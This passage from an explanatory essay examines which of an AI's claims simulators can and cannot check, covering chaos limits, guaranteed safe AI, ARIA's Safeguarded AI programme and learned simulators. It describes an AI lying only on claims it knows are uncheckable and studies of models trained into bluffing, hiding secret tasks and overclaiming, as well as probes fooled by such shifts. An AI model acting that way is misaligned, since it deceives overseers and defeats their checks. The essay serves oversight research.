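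The claim about the diamond is different because the laws of physics allow both a vault with a diamond and a vault with a glass copy. A simulator computes what follows from a starting state that somebody has to supply. Here, that state is what people want to know, so better physics wouldn't help. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that even a perfect account of physical laws can't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on what human cells are like.

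Physics can still help indirectly. A glass copy of the same size would weigh about 30% less than the diamond, so a scale under the pedestal could reveal a simple swap. But a thief could add weight to the copy, and the AI might control the scale.

### Sorting the claims by cause

Simulators fail to cover claims for at least eight reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Why a simulator can't check the claim | Example | Best substitute |
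|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the present state | "The diamond is on its pedestal." | Someone goes and looks |
| A sensor may give false readings | "There is no wind at the station." | A different kind of sensor, outside the AI's control |
| Small errors grow too fast | "It will rain here at noon in 60 days." | How often it rains at that time of year |
| The equations leave out a mechanism | "This cleaning fluid will crack the bracket within a year." | Loaded test pieces in the fluid |
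| The outcome depends on a person | "The buyer will hang a second lamp from the bracket." | Records of what similar buyers did |
| The run would cost too much | "This drug is safe to take for ten years." | Clinical trials, and simulations of single organs |
| The simulator has no such concept | "Somebody stole the diamond." | An agreed definition, and human judgement in borderline cases |
| The claim is about the AI itself | "I chose this steel because it is safer." | Comparing its words and actions under different incentives |

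A new measurement or a faster computer may make some of these claims checkable, and engineers can add a missing mechanism to the equations once they know about it. A claim can also be uncheckable for several reasons at once.

A sensor that gives false readings is more dangerous than a missing one because it can produce a confident wrong verdict. If the weather station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, a simulator that starts from its readings will contradict an AI that knows about the fault and honestly reports a breeze. In their version of this example, Friedl and colleagues suppose that the AI's answer is checked against observations from a different station. An engineer without a second station could still look for readings that don't fit together, such as calm air between two places with very different air pressure. This works for a broken gauge, but a capable AI that falsified the readings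 could make them all agree.

Human decisions are hard to predict, but checking a claim doesn't always require predicting them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible actions. For example, an engineer can check that a bracket holds every load up to 300 newtons that a buyer might hang on it. The check doesn't show which load the buyer will choose, and it doesn't cover actions outside the set.

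Checking a claim by simulation sometimes takes a lot of computation because the claim is too broad. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would mean simulating whole human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, for years. A commenter objects that the proposals Dickson criticises would check much narrower questions. Asking a narrower question is often the practical solution, although a drug that doesn't harm the simulated heart could still damage the liver.

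Missing concepts are partly a problem of translation. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues describe could easily report where the diamond is. "Stolen" is harder to translate, because the same movement of the diamond could be a theft or a delivery, depending on whether the owner objects to it or arranged it. An advanced AI may also think in terms that have no human equivalent, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would mean when a question matches nothing in the AI's picture of the world.

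Simulators cannot check claims about what the AI itself believes. Engineers can simulate the AI perfectly by running its program again, but this only reproduces the same answer. It doesn't show what beliefs the AI's internal numbers represent, so people still need tests that compare its answers with and without a motive to lie.

### Chaos and the predictability limit

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. While the error is small, it roughly doubles at regular intervals. If *e*₀ is the starting error and *T* is the doubling time, the error after a time *t* is

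$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

Setting this equal to the largest useful error, *e*max, gives the predictability limit:

$$t_{\max} = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}\right).$$

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.25 °C that doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 °C. The error reaches 8 °C after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add less than a week. A forecast that stayed useful for 60 days would need a starting error of less than a hundred-millionth of a degree.

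An AI with the same measurements should face much the same limit. If it is 99% sure of rain at noon in 60 days, a simulator can't show whether it will rain then, but it can show that tiny changes in today's weather lead to rain in some runs and dry weather in others. The engineer then has good reason to doubt the AI's confidence, unless the AI has information that the simulator lacks. Averages can be predictable much further ahead than single days, so a simulator may still be able to check a claim about how often it rains in spring.

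### An AI that knows where the checks stop

The language model in the SimulRAG system used a simulator's handbook to pick out claims that the simulator couldn't test. An AI under test could presumably sort its own claims in the same way, then mislead only on the ones that no one can check.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims about a building's security, and engineers check the 600 that their simulators cover and find no lies. If those 600 are typical of the claims a simulator can check, the AI lies in at most about 0.5% of such claims, with 95% confidence. But the result is almost no evidence about the other 400. The AI could have lied in half of those and still passed every check. More checks of the same kind would only make the engineers more certain about the kind of claims that simulators can check.

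This pattern doesn't require a plan to deceive. Even if a simulator grades every claim it covers correctly, the AI can still be dishonest about other claims, and unequal grading can teach it to prefer claims that nobody can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this happens. In one of its tasks, an AI judges whether a short program is correct. If the AI answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and a checker tries that input. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" goes unchecked and always gets the reward, even when the program is buggy.

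Let *b* be the reward for an unchecked "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the AI finds a valid input when it tries. On a buggy program, a bluff earns *b* and an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so honesty pays better if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of the AIs found valid inputs in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If a bluff and a confirmed bug earned equal rewards, this AI would do better to bluff. To change that, the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

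Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven sets of conditions covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in habitual bluffing. In six of the seven sets, they also found a ratio low enough that every run ended that way. Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 recovered, because the AI got better at finding valid answers during training and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing. Very generous rewards caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, two AIs recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

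One simulator run in which a bracket bends too far shows that the design is bad, at least within the validation domain, but no number of runs can show that it is safe under every possible load. A developer who rewards an AI for answering "safe" whenever the simulator finds no failure could therefore train it to say "safe" too often.

The experiment also suggests that the AIs still had the right answer. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe to the AI's internal activity on the logic puzzles. In ten AIs that ended up bluffing, the same probe still ranked a random pair of true and false cases correctly 92–99% of the time, but its scores had shifted. With its original cut-off, it misclassified 55–98% of the cases the AIs were bluffing about, so an engineer who reused it unchanged would have been falsely reassured. The AIs were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers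 set up the unchecked reward on purpose.

### Does honesty carry over?

The most direct evidence would come from claims that the AI wrongly believes nobody can check. Engineers could hide a camera in the vault, ask the AI about hundreds of events that only this camera recorded, and compare its answers with its answers about events it knows they can see. They should count only lies, because an honest AI may also make more mistakes about things it can't observe well. If the AI lied no more often about the hidden events, the engineers would have reason to trust similar claims that they can't check. They would need to keep the camera secret. They would still learn little about claims that no instrument can check, such as the AI's claims about its own reasons.

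As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether honesty about claims a simulator can check carries over to claims it can't. Friedl and colleagues list this kind of generalisation as a subject for future experiments. Research on other kinds of questions has had mixed results.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence, because honesty about simple facts carried over to a very different subject. They trained GPT-4.1, now an old AI, on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a question about school-level facts and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. They then gave the AI secret tasks, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip, and told it to keep them confidential. When asked directly, the original AI always denied having a secret task, while the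 trained one almost always admitted it and rarely confessed to a task it didn't have.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The effect on its honesty about secret tasks mostly disappeared when they trained it to label answers by what was actually true, but much of the effect returned when they trained it to label them by what it apparently believed. A simulator supplies labels of what is true, so training an AI to confess whenever the simulator contradicts it would make it confess to many honest errors and could teach it little about honesty. A developer should probably use only questions on which the AI's neutral answers agree with the simulator.

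It is also easier to train an AI to admit a secret task than to be honest about an uncheckable fact, because the task was written in the AI's instructions. The training reduced how often the AI obeyed such instructions over a user's conflicting request, from 72% to 61%, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI used a related method, training AIs to write a separate confession after each answer and rewarding the confession's honesty regardless of the answer's quality. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

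Probes may also carry over to claims that simulators cannot check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained probes on easy questions in contexts where an AI was truthful. The probes recovered much of the truth about hard questions in contexts where the AI answered falsely. But later tests suggest that such results depend on convenient data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built data sets with three difficulties: a feature more noticeable than truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, and questions without a clear answer. No method they tested worked reliably on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly.

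Claims about the physical world could easily have all three features. An AI may notice more readily whether a claim matches the simulator than whether it is true, most of a good AI's claims are true, and many uncheckable questions have no clear answer.

An AI's general ability is a poor substitute for this evidence. *K-Bench* (2026) tests AIs on real requests from scientists. The share of assessments that found overclaiming ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across AIs, and those with higher overall quality didn't consistently overclaim less. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had nearly equal overall scores, but overclaiming appeared in 9.7% of assessments for one and 32.6% for the other. Overclaiming can be careless rather than deliberate, so these figures don't measure lying. They do show that two AIs can produce work of similar quality but differ greatly in how accurately they report on it.

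### Guaranteed safe AI

An AI that is honest about claims simulators can check may not be honest about claims they can't, so another option is to extend the checks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for an AI's actions and call the approach guaranteed safe AI. Before anyone carries out the AI's plan, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the plan meets a safety specification, a precise description of which outcomes are acceptable. The proof relies on a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.

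The researchers rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- **Level 0:** there is no explicit world model.
- **Level 1:** a neural network has learned to imitate the world, but people can't read how it works.
- **Level 2:** a learned system proposes explanations of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to the explanations scientists already have.
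- **Level 3:** human experts have audited all the explanations of cause and effect.
- **Level 4:** a formal proof shows that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** no world model is necessary, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

These world models would often give limits instead of exact predictions. A claim that a part will stay below 50 °C can be true even if nobody can calculate its temperature. Such limits can cover some unknown inputs and human choices, much as worst-case bounds do, but they may be too wide to be useful. Confidence in them also falls over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof over *n* steps justifies a confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

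One reply to the objection from chaos is that an AI would be dangerous only if it could plan reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could use such models, because an AI may have an accurate picture of the world that its overseers can't read. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

A successful guarantee would make honesty less important, since a sound proof that the door will close holds whatever the AI believes. But honesty still matters when the specification refers to the AI's beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful, and acknowledge that checking compliance would require a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs.

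#### The critics

Many critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter answers that nobody could use those laws to predict how water freezes under pressure without looking at real ice. Even a participant who largely sided with Omohundro estimated that supercomputers at the time could simulate about two of the particles in an atomic nucleus from the most basic equations, while an oxygen nucleus has 16.

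Both sides have a point, but the critics' point matters more for checking claims. A complete set of laws is of little use to an engineer who lacks the computing power to apply it. In practice, engineers use approximations tested against experiments, so the limits of the validation domain still apply.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's supporters, argues that approximations can be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody had proved how large the error could be, but the robot could compete with human players. The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup if they diverge.

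One commenter, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, calls the idea of useful guarantees "risible". He likes the monitor but observes that nobody would need it if the guarantee were real. Another commenter asks how anyone could set sound limits on human psychology. The table-tennis robot is evidence for the critics' view as much as for the proposal, because it shows that a simulation can be useful without guaranteeing anything.

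#### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. ARIA originally planned to pay a team to train AIs for this kind of checking, but it ended the selection process. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AIs had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

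Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £18 million for training AIs now funds open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks early international agreement on this kind of checking is less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place for the programme to start, because software can be inspected in a way that a human body cannot. But starting there means the programme will probably do less to check physical claims in the near future. Ammann hopes to reach weather, climate and disease simulations later, but suggests that the aim there may have to change from proving correctness to proving consistency. Consistency is a much weaker test, because a simulation that leaves out friction can be perfectly consistent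 and still be wrong about real ramps.

### Learned simulators

Neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes might cover situations for which nobody has written equations. Researchers also call these networks world models, and the SmartVault's predictor is an imaginary example. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 papers on such systems from 2018 to June 2026. Only 34 papers, or 17%, made physics a principal contribution, while 125 focused on letting users control the scene. These figures don't measure how well the systems perform.

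Of the 163 papers in the survey that present a system, only six describe one that lets users read the state of an object or a physical parameter while it runs, which is a more worrying figure for anyone who wants to check a claim. Most of the other systems produce something closer to a video, so an engineer who wanted to know how far a bracket had dropped would have to measure it on the screen. The survey also describes common faults, including objects that appear or vanish without a cause. A learned simulator with that fault could show the diamond disappearing from the vault when nobody had taken it.

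A learned simulator needs its own validation, and good results from an ordinary simulator don't count towards it. Engineers can't verify it in the usual way, because it has no stated equations to solve correctly. The recordings it learned from serve as calibration data, so engineers can't also use them to test it. If the AI under test learned from the same recordings, the AI and the simulator may agree because they make the same mistakes.

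*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned simulator can make large errors when it lacks a mechanism. The researchers trained small networks on simulations of charged particles and shallow water. They built in some general physics, such as a friction term that can remove energy but never add it, and specified how certain quantities enter the equations. The networks could then predict the effect of a strength of gravity that was absent from the training data. But when the researchers changed a quantity whose role they hadn't specified, the errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than under the training conditions. Networks that were given the missing information succeeded. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because many different laws fit it equally well.

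The researchers also tested the ordinary simulators that supplied the training data. They ran each for 50,000 steps, at least 100 times the length of a training example, and checked whether energy and other conserved quantities stayed constant. The tests exposed two faults in the numerical methods and a force that particles wrongly exerted on themselves. Without these tests, the researchers would have blamed the learned networks for errors that came from the simulators.
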